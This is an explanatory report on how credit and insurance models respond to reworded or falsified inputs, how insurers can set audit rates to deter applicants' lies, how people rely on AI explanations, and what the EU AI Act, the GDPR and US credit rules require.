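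| Source of the new wording | Questions about pictures | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 25% |
| Program | 36% | 26% |
| Program suggests five, a person picks one | 45% | 33% |

People and the program did about equally well, but the two together did better than either alone. The program finds small changes that people overlook, and a person can quickly reject the ones that alter the meaning.

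### One rule for many failures

A developer can't read thousands of altered sentences one by one, so Ribeiro and colleagues summarise them as replacement rules. They choose rules that keep the meaning at least 90% of the time, cause many errors and overlap little.

One rule replaces "?" with "??". It made a model that answers questions about a text get 202 questions wrong that it had got right, about 3% of the total. When asked "How long is the Rhine?", the model answered 1,230 km, but with a second question mark it answered "more than 1,050,000". Another rule replaces "color" with "colour", which changed 2.2% of the correct answers in a model that answers questions about pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the training data came mainly from Americans.

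These rules also need human review. Experts accepted an average of only 8.7 of 20 rules for questions about pictures, compared with 17.3 for film reviews.

After people approve a rule, developers can apply it to the training data and retrain the model. The next table shows error rates before and after retraining. The rule test contains reworded versions of inputs that the original model got right.

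| Model | Ordinary test, before | Ordinary test, after | Rule test, before | Rule test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about pictures | 44.4% | 45.7% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Film reviews | 22.1% | 21.3% | 12.6% | 3.4% |

The models became much less sensitive to these rewordings, with little effect on their ordinary accuracy. But the rule test uses the same rules as the retraining, so it doesn't show whether the models also handle other changes better.

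### Rewording questions to language models

Large language models answer a written *prompt*, and people can phrase the same request in many ways. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects measurements of how much the phrasing matters. One study found gaps of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between prompts that differed only in formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and separators. In another, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with the worst wording and about 55% with the best. A third study of 20 models and 39 tasks found that rewording the prompt could change which model scored best.

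All three studies date from 2024, so the sizes of these gaps may not apply to current models. The gap between the best and worst wording also grows with the number of wordings the researchers try. If accuracy across wordings is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected gap is about 15 points with 10 wordings and 25 with 100. This gap describes extreme cases better than what a typical user experiences.

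*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found much less sensitivity in a test of what language models choose to protect first, for example a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. The researchers reworded 262 prompts and kept only versions that passed checks on meaning, the limits of the task, natural English and whether the wording had really changed. They ran each new version four times on each of four models. No model showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the living subject first.

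This is good evidence that the study's overall results don't depend on its wording. It is weaker evidence about single answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If 20 answers switched from the dog to the watercolour and 20 others switched the other way, the average would stay the same. A user who relies on one answer needs to know how often answers switch in either direction.

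Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester should first repeat the original wording to measure how often this happens. If two runs of the same prompt disagree 5% of the time and two different wordings disagree 8% of the time, rewording accounts for only about 3 percentage points of the disagreement.

Researchers are still working out why harmless changes have such effects. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the language model as a mathematical function and approximates it with a Taylor expansion, the kind of approximation Liu and colleagues use to connect explanations with attacks. In this approximation, the effect of a rewording depends on how far it moves the model's numerical representation of the prompt and how sensitive the output is to movement in that direction. Prompts that mean the same to a person can still be far apart in that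 representation.

### Which words an answer depends on

The leave-one-out method from the previous section is a simple way to find out which words matter. Fazla and colleagues apply it to text by hiding one word at a time and recording how far the model's score for the correct answer falls. For short texts, this takes far fewer queries than LIME, which normally uses 5,000 altered copies of a text.

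Suppose a classifier gives the review "Excellent film" a score of 3.0 for "positive". Hiding "excellent" lowers the score to 0.5, and hiding "film" lowers it to 1.8. Each word's importance is the drop in score, which is 2.5 for "excellent" and 1.2 for "film". The first is reasonable, but the second is suspicious because "film" doesn't indicate quality.

Hiding a word leaves an incomplete sentence, and the gap itself may partly cause the lower score. Replacing the word with a synonym is a fairer test. When Ribeiro and colleagues replaced "film" with "movie" in a review that began "Excellent film", their classifier's output changed from positive to negative. Anyone who reads both versions can see that the second label is wrong.

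## Applicants who know what will be checked

People who apply for a loan or insurance can adapt to the way a company treats them, whereas a film review doesn't change when someone tests a classifier on it. If applicants learn which facts an insurer verifies, some will lie about other facts instead. An insurer therefore needs to consider what applicants expect it to check when it chooses which facts to verify.

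*Strategic classification* is the study of how to classify people who respond to the classifier. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game with two moves. The decision-maker first chooses a classifier, and each person then decides whether to change their features, at some cost. The decision-maker wants to classify people correctly according to their original features.

An applicant can respond by improving, which changes the true input, or by misreporting, which changes only the declared input. Paying off a debt, for example, is an improvement that may make someone a better risk, so a lender has reason to encourage improvement and discourage misreporting.

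### Lies that avoid the checks

The earlier model with four declarations requires a stable job (J) and either savings (S) or no earlier default (D). If an applicant answers yes to everything, checking J and S is enough.

Suppose the insurer turns this into a fixed rule and checks J and S on every form. An applicant with a job, no savings and an earlier default can then admit to having no savings and lie only about the default. Both answers pass the checks, and the model accepts someone it would have rejected on the true data.

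The insurer can close this gap by computing a new list for each form, here J and D. But it then has to check everything on the list, because applicants can lie about any fact it skips. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, found that changes to features an expert is unlikely to examine could reverse most credit decisions.

Checking facts at random costs less than checking all of them, and applicants can't know in advance which lies will go unchecked. The insurer then has to decide how often to check each fact.

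### When lying stops paying

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a firm that chooses both its scoring rule and how often to check each feature. In most earlier models, the firm controls only the scoring rule. If a useful feature is easy to fake, that firm can only give it less weight or drop it, which hurts the honest applicants the feature would have helped.

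Suppose an applicant's score is too low by g. Acceptance is worth u₊ to them, rejection is worth 0, and getting caught in a lie is worth u₋, which is zero or negative. Faking feature j costs c per unit, and each unit adds w to the score, so a big enough lie costs gc/w. If the firm detects lies about this feature with probability p, a liar can expect

(1 − p)u₊ + pu₋ − gc/w = u₊ − pΔ − gc/w,

where Δ = u₊ − u₋ is what a liar loses when the firm catches them.

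An honest applicant can improve at a cost of h, which leaves u₊ − h, or give up, which leaves 0. The better of these is u₊ − min(h, u₊). Lying therefore offers no advantage if

pΔ ≥ min(h, u₊) − gc/w.

The right-hand side is the gain from faking, which is what the applicant saves compared with the honest alternative. To deter the lie, the chance of detection times the loss when caught must at least equal this gain.

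In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, an applicant needs one more point. They can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, raise their income for 0.8, fake their income for 0.3 or fake their assets for 0.2. Each feature has a weight of 1, acceptance is worth 1, and getting caught is worth −1, so Δ is 2. The first two rows of the table come from the example, and the others apply the same formula to different rates.

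| Chance of detection | Cost of faking income | Cost of faking assets | Cost of the credential | Applicant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for both | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Fakes assets |
| 40% for both | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Earns the credential |
| 20% for assets only | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Fakes income |
| 15% for income, 20% for assets | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Has nothing to gain by lying |

Faking income saves 0.3 compared with earning the credential, so a detection rate of 0.3/2 = 15% is just enough to deter it. Faking assets saves 0.4, so deterring it takes a detection rate of 20%. In the third row, the firm checks only assets, so the applicant fakes their income instead.

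If a check always catches a lie, the rates in the last row require an average of 0.35 checks per application, compared with two if the firm verifies both facts every time. If checks catch only half of all lies, the firm has to check twice as often. Random checks give a weaker guarantee than a sufficient list. Applicants who lie do worse on average, but someone who lies about their assets still goes undetected 80% of the time.

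The formula requires a much higher detection rate for age. A 47-year-old can't become 46, so answering honestly means rejection. If writing 46 takes no effort, the lie gains the full value of acceptance, which is 1. With Δ = 2, the insurer has to detect half of all such lies. If it rejects liars but imposes no further penalty, Δ is 1 and it has to detect every one. Checking an identity card is cheap, so an insurer can reasonably do it on every application where age matters.

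The model assumes that a large lie is no easier to detect than a small one. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when larger lies are easier to detect, an applicant may do better by telling several small lies about different features.

### Dividing checks among features

The firm's problem is easy when each applicant has only one feature worth faking. A slight increase in a feature's detection rate deters the applicants whose gain from lying was just above the old limit. The firm should spend its next euro on the feature where this deters the group most valuable to deter, which may not be the feature with the largest lies. Repeating this step gives the best division of the budget if the groups get less valuable to deter as the rate rises and each further increase costs at least as much as the last.

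Deterring lies is harder when applicants can switch between them. If an applicant can fake either income or assets, checking only one won't deter them, so the firm has to check both.

Suppose a firm can check only three of five features, A to E. There are five equally large groups of applicants, and each can fake either of two features: A or B, A or C, B or C, A or D, and D or E. Checking A, B and C deters the first three groups, because both of the features they could fake are checked. Checking A, D and E deters only the last two.

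With five features, the firm can compare all ten combinations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the problem with many features is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. They show that it includes a known hard problem, finding the k points in a network with the most links among them.

There is probably no efficient way to find even a plan guaranteed to be as close to the best one as the firm likes. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that such a method would give much faster algorithms than any now known for a very wide class of hard problems.

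The difficulty arises when lies overlap and the number of checks is also capped. If the firm can buy any number of checks at a set price and only wants to deter lies, it can find the best plan efficiently. For example, an insurer that pays an outside company for each document it verifies has an easier planning problem than one with a fixed team of investigators. If applicants report only a few facts themselves, either insurer can find the best plan exactly.

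### Why more checking can do harm

Checks sometimes flag honest people, for example when an employer's records are out of date. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that beyond a certain point, extra checking only adds to these mistakes.

In an invented case based on their model, 800 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and the other 200 cannot improve and will lie if they expect to gain from it. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's utility, lying subtracts 0.2, and Δ is 2. The firm must therefore detect (1 − 0.2)/2 = 40% of lies to deter them. The chance that it wrongly flags an honest applicant is one twentieth of the chance that it detects a lie.

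| Detection rate | Applicants who lie | Liars caught | Honest applicants flagged | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| 39% | 200 | 78 | 16 | 862 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 16 | 984 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 40 | 960 |

At 40%, nobody lies any more, so everyone the firm flags is honest. An insurer that judged its checks by how many liars they caught might decide they were useless and cut them back, and applicants would start lying again.

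Real applicants differ in how much they lose when caught, so lying would stop more gradually. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that tolerating some lying can be best, because deterring the people with the least to lose may not be worthwhile.

A firm can also deter lies with fewer checks and a harsher penalty. In the example, detecting 8% of lies with Δ = 10 deters lying as much as detecting 40% with Δ = 2. The firm would then flag about 3 honest applicants instead of 16, but each would lose 10 instead of 2.

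Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the harm to a wrongly accused person grows faster than the penalty. A firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts it prefers milder penalties and more checks. If the harm grows with the square of Δ, the planner's best penalty doesn't depend on how tempting the lie is, so the planner responds to a more tempting lie by checking more, not by raising the penalty. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), a study of decision-makers who withhold advice on how to improve, also warns that penalties can fall on truthful people.

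### Choosing which people to check

An insurer may prefer to pick whole applications and verify everything in them. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study an agency that can audit a limited number of people. The agency knows some facts about each person from other records and relies on the person for the rest. An audit reveals any lie, and the liar then loses the benefit, worth 1, and pays a fine c. If the chance of an audit is p, lying gains

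1 − (1 + c)p.

When everyone above a score threshold gets the benefit, the best policy is to give everyone who could have gained by lying the same chance of being audited. The agency can skip people whose known facts form a sufficient set, because those facts already guarantee acceptance. It should always audit anyone whose form is impossible. If 600 people could have gained by lying and the agency can audit 150 of them, the audit probability p is 25%, and a fine of 3 removes the expected gain from lying.

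The rates should be equal because, in this model, all successful lies are equally easy to tell. If the agency audited some accepted forms less often, applicants would submit forms like those.

The earlier case for checking applications near the decision boundary is weaker if applicants know which ones will be checked. Suppose an insurer accepts people with an income of at least 37 thousand and verifies only those who declare less than 40 thousand. Someone who knows this can declare 50 thousand and avoid the check.

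In practice, a large lie may contradict other records or require a better forgery, and Estornell and colleagues do not account for this. An insurer could therefore check a share of all applications that might have gained from a lie, and a larger share of those near the boundary.

The problem is harder when a lender has money for only k loans and gives them to the k applicants with the highest scores. Removing a liar then frees a loan for someone else, so the value of a lie depends on the other applicants. Deciding whom to audit can be NP-hard even with four applicants. Auditing all k winners equally is a reasonable substitute. With B audits, the largest gain from lying under this policy is at most 1 − (1 + c)B/k higher than under the best policy, or no higher if that figure is negative.

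### Evidence from lending and insurance

These models assume that people weigh the chance of getting caught. Field experiments suggest that many respond to it, though not always strongly.

The most relevant experiment took place at a bank for small businesses in the Philippines. Römer, Mußhoff and colleagues (2017), in *Truth and consequences*, randomly assigned some loan applicants to a *bogus pipeline*, a technique that makes people believe someone can check their answers. These applicants reported lower incomes than the control group, especially at the bottom of the income range. The control group later had more late payments. Both results fit the idea that some applicants overstate their income when they don't expect a check, which hides risk from the lender.

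*Counteracting dishonesty strategies* (Christodoulou, Samuell and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with a life insurer in Australia and New Zealand, where smokers can pay up to twice as much as non-smokers. Before the experiment, only 4.5% of applicants told a financial adviser that they had smoked in the past year, although about 13% to 14% of adults in the two countries smoked daily. The insurer had no practical way to check, because a medical test would have put customers off.

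In the experiment, the insurer asked applicants about smoking again during a later recorded phone call. It reminded all 4,101 of them of their legal duty to answer accurately. Before the reminder, one group heard that false answers could raise prices for other customers, and another heard about the insurer's good works. The table shows the net share who changed their answer from non-smoker to smoker.

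| Message | Applicants | Changed to smoker | Final share of smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder only | 1,311 | 3.0% | 7.9% |
| Harm to other customers | 1,433 | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| Insurer's good works | 1,357 | 4.4% | 9.8% |

The formal call produced many new admissions even without an extra message, but it differed from the first conversation in several ways. The effect of the messages is less certain. Christodoulou and colleagues report a p-value of 0.003 for the message about the insurer's good works, but their test treats the control group's rate as exact. Allowing for chance in both groups raises the p-value to about 0.06. All three groups still reported far less smoking than the general population, so appeals to honesty are a poor substitute for verification.

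Warnings about punishment have had mixed results. In *Situational Deterrence and Claim Padding*, Blais and Bacher (2007) randomly selected some people claiming for household theft at four insurers and sent them a letter about the penalties for fraud. Those people were less likely to exaggerate their claims. An earlier report by Bâcher and Blais found that the control group claimed somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

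Insurers should ignore a much-cited 2012 study which reported that people are more honest if they promise to tell the truth before giving information. The study relied on fabricated data, as Insurance Thought Leadership's *A Behavioral Science Scandal* describes.

None of these experiments varied the checking rate for individual facts or measured whether people shifted their lies from one fact to another. An insurer could test this by announcing different checking rates to randomly chosen groups of applicants and then verifying a random sample of answers about each fact.

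### What to disclose

Lenders often keep their scoring rules secret to prevent manipulation. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured the loss caused by disclosing such rules in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built an app that imitated digital lenders by recording how people used their phones. Regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid people whom a model classified as, for example, high earners.

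Researchers first paid participants to change individual habits, to learn how easily people could manipulate each one. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on other people. The researchers then built a model that gave less weight to habits that were easy to change. Disclosing the rule reduced the performance of standard models by 23% on average, and that of the new model by about 8%.

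This is good evidence that a lender can publish a rule without making it useless. But the participants actually changed their phone use, which takes far more effort than writing a false number on a form. A lender that published its rule without verifying applicants' answers might lose much more.

Hiding the rule also has drawbacks. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, note that people try to work out a hidden rule and manipulate it too. They define the *price of opacity* as the extra prediction error caused by hiding the rule, and give a condition under which it is positive. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that hiding the current rule can lead to many more mistakes when people respond to old rules, such as last year's admission cut-offs.

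However, some uncertainty among applicants can help the decision-maker. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) proves that the best random choice among several classifiers is never worse than the best single one, because applicants don't know which they will face. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that a decision-maker who learns over many rounds can do better by revealing its random choices than by hiding them. Whether secrecy helps therefore depends on what applicants know and how they respond.

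The case for openness is stronger for checks, because applicants respond to the detection rate they expect. In the credential example, a 20% detection rate for assets is enough to deter applicants from lying about them. If applicants believe the rate is 5%, they expect faking assets to cost 0.3 instead of 0.6, and some will try it. Announcing the true rate would deter them without extra checks. If applicants overestimate the rate, secrecy deters more, but Ebrahimi and Franceschetti do not consider that case. An insurer can announce how often it checks each fact while keeping secret which applications it will check.

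Disclosing the facts that decided one application is riskier. It helps an honest applicant correct a mistake, find the right document or improve, but it also tells a dishonest one what to change. It can also mislead honest applicants. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows that people who see only an explanation, not the full model, may misinterpret it and make changes that leave them worse off.

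The risk of telling applicants what would change a decision depends on the fact disclosed. If a rejected 47-year-old learns that the model would have accepted a 46-year-old, they can use that information only by lying about their age. An applicant who learns that a credential would be enough can earn it, and a liar gains little if the insurer verifies every credential. Apart from any legal duty to give reasons, an insurer should be most willing to disclose facts that applicants can improve and that it can verify, and it should verify the facts it discloses.

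## What users and auditors can learn from the checks

An applicant who has to send in an identity card may ask why, and a regulator may ask whether such requests catch any lies. Renard and colleagues call their proposal a human-interpretable defence because it gives a person a short list of facts to check. The defence is understandable in practice only if the list describes how the model behaves near the application, the recipient can act on it, and an outsider can use a record of the checks to judge how well they work.

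### Whether the list describes the model

A list from a local surrogate can mislead, as when it put age third in the German Credit example. An insurer can reduce this problem by attaching a test to each entry. The entry for age would then be "accepted at 46, rejected at 47, everything else unchanged" instead of "age, 0.10". Anyone who can query the model can repeat that test with two submissions, whatever method found it.

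The test doesn't show that the list is complete. Showing that requires one of the guaranteed sets of checks described earlier. The entry also describes only the model, so if the jump between 46 and 47 is an artefact, the list accurately describes a mistake.

### Whether people use explanations well

Renard and colleagues did not test their list on the experts who would use it. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people get advice from an AI system, with or without an explanation. The main worry is *overreliance*, which means following the advice when it is wrong.

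The most encouraging result comes from a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), in which 208 people judged claims with the help of an AI system and could open two documents with evidence about each claim. They used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Use of wrong predictions ranged from 32% to 39% across the three conditions, but use of correct predictions rose and fell with it. The gap stayed at 37 to 39 percentage points, so people told good advice from bad about equally well in all three conditions.

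*Show me the evidence* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, found that explanations based on the evidence did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation. Participants valued the evidence itself most. Most of them (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

Explanations had a clearer effect in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which covered 6,400 decisions on census and student data. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction (p = 0.03), but this helps only when the AI is right. The published statistics imply 320 participants and, if the groups were equal in size, a moderate difference of about 0.45 standard deviations.

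*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined decisions where the AI disagreed with a person's first choice, separating cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people with no AI experience who read a text explanation switched to its answer 73.3% of the time. Experienced people did so 36.9% of the time with text, but 59.0% with bar charts. Software often displays feature importances as bar charts, so an insurer should test that format before giving it to experienced staff. Even with text, experienced people switched to the AI's answer only 51.1% of the time when it was right.

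Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies. In one, which used a reasoning task called RAVEN, seeing the AI's prediction improved people's accuracy, but adding an explanation raised only their confidence. In a later comparison on RAVEN, people given written explanations corrected the fewest AI errors, but the differences were not statistically significant. On another task, people given explanations corrected the most errors.

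A case handler has a big advantage over most of these participants, because an identity card settles the applicant's age without the handler having to judge whether the model's reasoning is sound. The remaining danger is that the handler trusts the list too much and overlooks a suspicious fact that isn't on it.

An insurer could measure this by adapting the design of *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). In that experiment, people learned to predict a classifier's answers from heatmaps that overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the region that really distinguished the classes. They practised on 20 cases with feedback and then did 20 without it. Case handlers could work through applications with known false facts in the same way, using lists that include the false fact in 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of cases. The insurer would then count how many of the unlisted false facts they find.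 Detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations between two groups would take about 80 handlers per group.

### Four readers

The applicant needs to know why the insurer wants this document. One sentence is enough, such as "We ask for proof of age when age could change the decision." This is true and avoids accusing applicants of lying, which matters because only about 16% of the people near the boundary had lied in the earlier calculation. How much more the insurer should reveal depends on what a dishonest applicant could do with the information.

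The case handler needs to know which fact to verify, what evidence would settle it and what to do if the evidence contradicts the form. Under the income rule, the handler can act on "a payslip showing at least 37 thousand, if the 6 years of employment are confirmed", but not on an importance of 0.43.

The insurer's internal validator, who tests the model before and during its use, needs to compare many lists. A single form whose decision flips between ages 46 and 47 may be a borderline case. If hundreds of otherwise different forms flip at the same age, the model has probably learned to change its output abruptly there, and the validator should check whether the training data support that change. The German Credit list also includes "foreign worker", with an importance of 0.07. A handler might respond by asking for residence papers, but the validator should ask why the model uses that feature.

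An external auditor needs totals for how often the model triggered a check, how often the check found a false statement, and how often the correction changed the decision, broken down by applicant group.

### A record of one case

Here is a possible record for an applicant who answered yes to all four questions in the earlier model: a stable job (J), savings (S), no earlier default (D) and home ownership (H).

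| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Reason for selection | Decision depends on unverified facts |
| Model's answer | Accept |
| Smallest lies that would have worked | J alone; S and D together |
| Documents requested | Employer's letter for J, credit report for D |
| Findings | J confirmed; credit report shows an earlier default |
| Model's answer to the corrected form | Accept |
| Smallest lies that would now work | J alone; S alone |
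| Further document | Bank statement; S confirmed |
| Outcome | Accepted; one false statement, no false acceptance |
| Not checked | H |

The outcome entry records separately that the applicant made a false statement about the default and that the model would also have accepted a truthful answer. An insurer that reported this case as a prevented loss would exaggerate what its checks achieve.

An auditor can test the final guarantee with four queries, one for each combination of D and H with J and S kept at yes. The model should accept all four. The record should include the model's version number, because a later version may give different answers.

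### What the totals show

Suppose an auditor compares two groups of 1,000 accepted applicants. Group A is the one from the earlier calculation. In group B, the same number of people lie, but more honest applicants are near the decision boundary.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who lied | 20 | 20 |
| Applicants checked | 116 | 250 |
| Lies found | 18 | 18 |
| Honest applicants checked | 98 of 980 (10%) | 232 of 980 (24%) |

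The checks catch 90% of the liars in both groups, yet honest people in group B are more than twice as likely to have to prove something. The two groups lie equally often, but someone who looked only at the share of checks that found a lie, 15.5% in A and 7.2% in B, might conclude that people in B lie less.

To fill in the first row, the auditor also needs a random sample of the unchecked applications, and a small sample leaves much uncertainty. If an auditor verifies 100 of the 884 unchecked applications in group A and finds no lies, the 884 could still include about 25 liars at the usual 95% confidence level, more than the 18 the checks caught.

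### Explanations from an interested party

The company writes the record, and it may prefer some findings to others. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing from an explanation, from adversarial ones. A developer debugging a model is in a cooperative setting, but a bank that expects a customer to contest a refused loan is in an adversarial one and has a reason to give the explanation that is hardest to challenge. By this distinction, the validator and the case handler can usually trust the insurer's list, while the applicant and the external auditor have less reason to.

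The bank can hide a reason for its decision without lying. Suppose the four-declaration model rejects someone with a stable job, no savings and an earlier default. Either savings or a clean record alone would have reversed the decision. If the bank suspects that its default data are wrong, it can truthfully cite only the missing savings, and the applicant may never learn that the default mattered. Bordt and colleagues argue that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable in realistic applications, which have dozens or hundreds of features.

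They conclude that an examiner can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually do better to test decisions directly. This is a serious objection to treating importance scores as audit evidence, but a much weaker one to entries such as "accepted at 46, rejected at 47", which are tests of decisions. An insurer can also reduce its discretion by recording every smallest change it finds, or by fixing the rule for choosing among them in advance.

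*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies auditors who collect decisions and explanations and look for contradictions between them. The number of queries they need depends on how local the explanations are, and it can be very large, especially with many features. If an explanation is meant to hold for only one in a million applications, an auditor who draws applications at random needs about a million to expect one that could contradict it. An auditor who can choose the queries has an easier task, because they can resubmit the explained application with one value changed.

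*XAudit* (2022) found that every type of explanation it tested significantly reduced the average number of queries an auditor needs, although the worst cases were much less favourable. It left incorrect explanations to future research, so the reduction is least certain when the auditor distrusts the company. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys evidence that people can make explanations misleading, including those from local surrogates.

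An auditor who wants to recompute a list therefore needs more than the list:

- a frozen copy of the model, or at least the ability to query one
- the form exactly as the model received it
- the code, settings and random seed of the method that produced the list
- the data the method used to scale features and draw samples

To recompute a guaranteed set of checks, an auditor usually needs the model's internals as well. The auditor also has to confirm that the frozen copy is the model that made the decisions. One way is to resubmit past applications and compare its answers with the decision letters applicants received, which the company can't alter afterwards.

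Some models make recomputation easier. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) describes XSEC, a neural network that calculates its explanation from the same quantities as its prediction. XSEC averaged 97.33% accuracy on five security tasks, such as detecting malware and phishing sites, but none involved credit. It always gives the same input the same feature scores, so an auditor can recompute them and check for an exact match. Saving the random seed makes LIME or Local Adversarial Detection repeatable too. In either case, matching results show that the company ran the calculation it described, but the auditor still has to judge whether that calculation was sensible.

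### What the EU's AI Act asks

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III, which lists most of them by use, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The exception probably covers a tool that selects facts to check if it only looks for false statements. It doesn't cover the credit model behind the tool, so the two could fall into different categories. The insurer would find it hard to invoke the exception if it also used the tool's output to judge whether someone will repay.

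The annex also lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but it doesn't name credit insurance. A model that predicts whether a person will default probably counts as evaluating creditworthiness, though an insurer could argue otherwise.

Most of the duties don't apply yet. When the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, Euronews (2025) named the assessment of loan applications among the uses affected. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then moved the starting date for systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers these duties:

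- Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output, override it and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much.
- Article 15 requires accuracy, as well as the robustness and cybersecurity measures mentioned in the first section.
- Article 26 requires companies that use the system to follow its instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it and keep its logs.

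If a private lender puts a credit model into service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to the model only if its design changes significantly after that date. A lender could therefore use an old model for years without meeting the rules, although improving the model's robustness might count as a significant change.

Companies also lack detailed guidance on how much robustness is enough. A system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law. But by October 2026, only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

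Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most Annex III systems and applies when a decision based on their output significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful. A rejected applicant could use it, but an accepted applicant who only has to send in a payslip probably can't.

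The starting date of this right is less clear. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, which don't contain Article 86, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

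### Explaining a refusal in Europe and the United States

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives European applicants a right to information about automated decisions, so they don't have to wait for the AI Act. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts the leading case, C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as too low.

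The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a person subject to an automated decision must receive an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough to show which of her data the company used and how. Neither the bare algorithm nor a description of every computing step is enough. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to keep details secret must show them to the authority or court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right to know. An insurer worried about manipulation can raise that concern there, but it can't refuse outright to give an explanation.

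In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision, or tell them they can ask for these reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and the official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

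The facts that could most easily reverse a decision aren't always the main reasons for it. Under the income rule, someone with an income of 34 thousand and 10 years of employment scores 34 + 5 = 39, just short of the required 40. With two more years of employment they would be accepted, so a search for small changes lists employment.

The commentary suggests another method, which compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed. Suppose those people average 38 points for income and 2 for employment. The applicant has 34 and 5, so income is the reason for the refusal. Giving employment as the reason would be misleading, because the applicant scored above the average on it.

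### Which duties the list can help with

| Duty | What the list can contribute | What the company still has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (Article 15) | Which false facts would change a decision, and the checks against them | Evidence of accuracy and of protection against other attacks |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Where a decision is fragile | Trained staff with the authority to override the model |
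| Explanation (Article 86) | Facts on which one decision depended | An account of the model's role in the whole procedure |
| Information about the logic (GDPR) | How different data would have changed the result | The procedure actually applied, which a surrogate only imitates |
| Reasons for refusal (US) | Candidates for the reasons | A method that identifies the principal ones |

Insurers would have to run the search again to meet most of the duties in the last three rows, because the defence produces lists for accepted applicants and these duties mainly protect rejected ones. The new search is the same, except that it looks for nearby acceptances instead of nearby rejections.

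Testing whether the model discriminates requires figures by group, which a list for a single application cannot provide. Comparing age groups is fairly simple because the form already asks for age, but comparing ethnic groups requires data that EU law protects more strictly. A new Article 4a of the AI Act lets companies process such data to detect bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It also forbids giving other parties access to the data. An insurer that relies on this article would therefore probably have to calculate the ethnic comparison itself, and the external auditor would see the method and the totals but not the individual records.
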